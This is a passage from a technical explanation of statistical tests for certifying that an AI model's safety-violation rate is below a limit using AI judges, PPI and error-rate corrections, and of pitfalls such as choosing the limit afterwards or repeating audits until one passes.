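J² > [ α²·q1(1 − q1)/θ + (1 − α)²·q0(1 − q0)/(1 − θ) ] / [ θ(1 − θ) ].

For a limit of 3% and a true rate of 2%, the running classifier fails the condition, because J² is 0.57 and the right side is 2.5. To meet the condition with the same sensitivity, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 4.5% to about 0.5%. The condition is slightly too strict because the derivation uses a smaller margin for the human-label test than the paper's procedure does, but the running classifier misses the threshold by too much for this to change the result.

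Restricting the estimated error rates to a range known beforehand can narrow the gap. Shen and colleagues developed this idea into their constrained fit. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, the restriction raised power most with fewer than 50 labels. However, their tight ranges lay within 1% to 5% of the true values, and a developer who knew the error rates that well would have little need for the audit. If a true error rate lies outside the range, false passes can exceed 5%.

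### Tests on simulated and real data

Feng and colleagues first simulated a limit of 25% with 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, repeating each setting 1,000 times. In one series they fixed the sensitivity at 0.95 and raised the false-positive rate. False passes stayed below 5% throughout. Their test had clearly more power than human labels alone when the false-positive rate was 5%, but equal or less power when it was 50%. By their formula, a model with a true violation rate of 15% would pass about 99% of the time with a false-positive rate of 5%, 57% with one of 25% and 27% with one of 50%. With human labels alone it would pass about 79% of the time.

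They then used three real data sets, again with 1,000 repetitions, and varied the limit from 1% to 99%. For the Jigsaw comments and the Hate Speech tweets, the models under test were small Qwen and Llama classifiers, and a failure was a wrong label. For SafeRLHF, a failure was an unsafe answer from Alpaca-7B. The judges were four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

All the tests kept false passes to about 5%. Feng and colleagues' test had more power than human labels alone when the judge was good or the model under test was poor. PPI and its variants usually had even more power, especially with poor judges, but none matched the version with known error rates. These results support the ranking of methods at moderate failure rates but are little help with rare violations, since one of the models failed on 41% of tweets.

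The PPI tests in the paper need to be changed before anyone uses them on rare violations. They calculate the margin from the rate found in the audit instead of from the limit, so an audit that finds few violations by chance also gets a narrow margin. For example, at a weight of zero and a limit of 3%, the paper's version of PPI++ would pass a model with up to 22 violations in 1,000. A model exactly at the limit would have 22 or fewer, and so pass, about 8% of the time.

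Feng and colleagues concede that PPI usually has more power, but they prefer explicit error rates because these show how the judge goes wrong and help an evaluator choose a better judge. The developer can publish the error rates for that good reason and still base the decision on PPI++. A better argument for their test is that, like the Rogan–Gladen estimator, it can use an audit from a population with a different violation rate.

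### Choosing the limit or the classifier afterwards

The limit has to be set before anyone sees the result, based on a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. If the developer first sees the flagged rate of 5.5% and then announces a limit of 3%, which the model passes, the claim that the rate is below 3% is still sound, because the lowest limit a model can pass is an upper confidence bound on its rate. But the limit no longer works as a condition for release, because a worse model would have passed a looser limit chosen in the same way.

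Running several judges and reporting only the one that passes the model invalidates the claim, for the same reason that tuning a judge on the audit labels makes it look more accurate than it is. Feng and colleagues require either a separate set of labels for choosing the judge or a correction for the number of judges tried.

Developers should also choose the test before seeing the results. With a limit of 2.7%, the model in the running example would pass by PPI or PPI++ and fail by the other two methods. A developer who ran all four tests and reported a pass if any of them passed would have a false-pass rate above 5%, even if each test alone had a rate of at most 5%.

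### Testing until something passes

If a model's violation rate is exactly at the limit, it has a 5% chance of passing each fresh audit. After ten independent audits, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Redrawing only the scored set raises the chance of a pass much less, because at the 5% limit about 99% of the variance comes from the audit. The valid way to use ten audits is to pool their labels and run one test. A developer who wants to check the result as labels come in needs a confidence sequence.

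The same thing happens when a developer tests many candidate models and releases any that passes. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulated candidates that all lost slightly more quality than permitted. With 100 candidates and an uncorrected 5% test, 97.5% of searches ended in a harmful release, although each candidate had about a 3.6% chance of passing.

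Bonferroni's correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, and it reduced harmful releases in that simulation to 3.0%. It works even when the tests share an audit and their errors therefore tend to be correlated. For ten candidates and a limit of 5%, it lowers the critical flagged rate in the running example from 7.0% to 6.3%, so the model would still pass. The developer has to count every candidate tested, including those that failed. Alternatively, the developer can try any number of candidates on one set of data, pick one, and test it once on fresh data at the full 5% significance level.

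Requiring a model to pass several tests has the opposite effect, since each extra test can only remove candidates. But tests that share a classifier tend to make the same mistakes. *The Price of Correlated Tests* estimates how many tests a developer needs if 99% of released models are to be good. With independent tests, eight are enough, and 66% of the good models pass all of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the tests' underlying scores, the developer needs 5,182 tests, and fewer than 10% of the good models pass them all.
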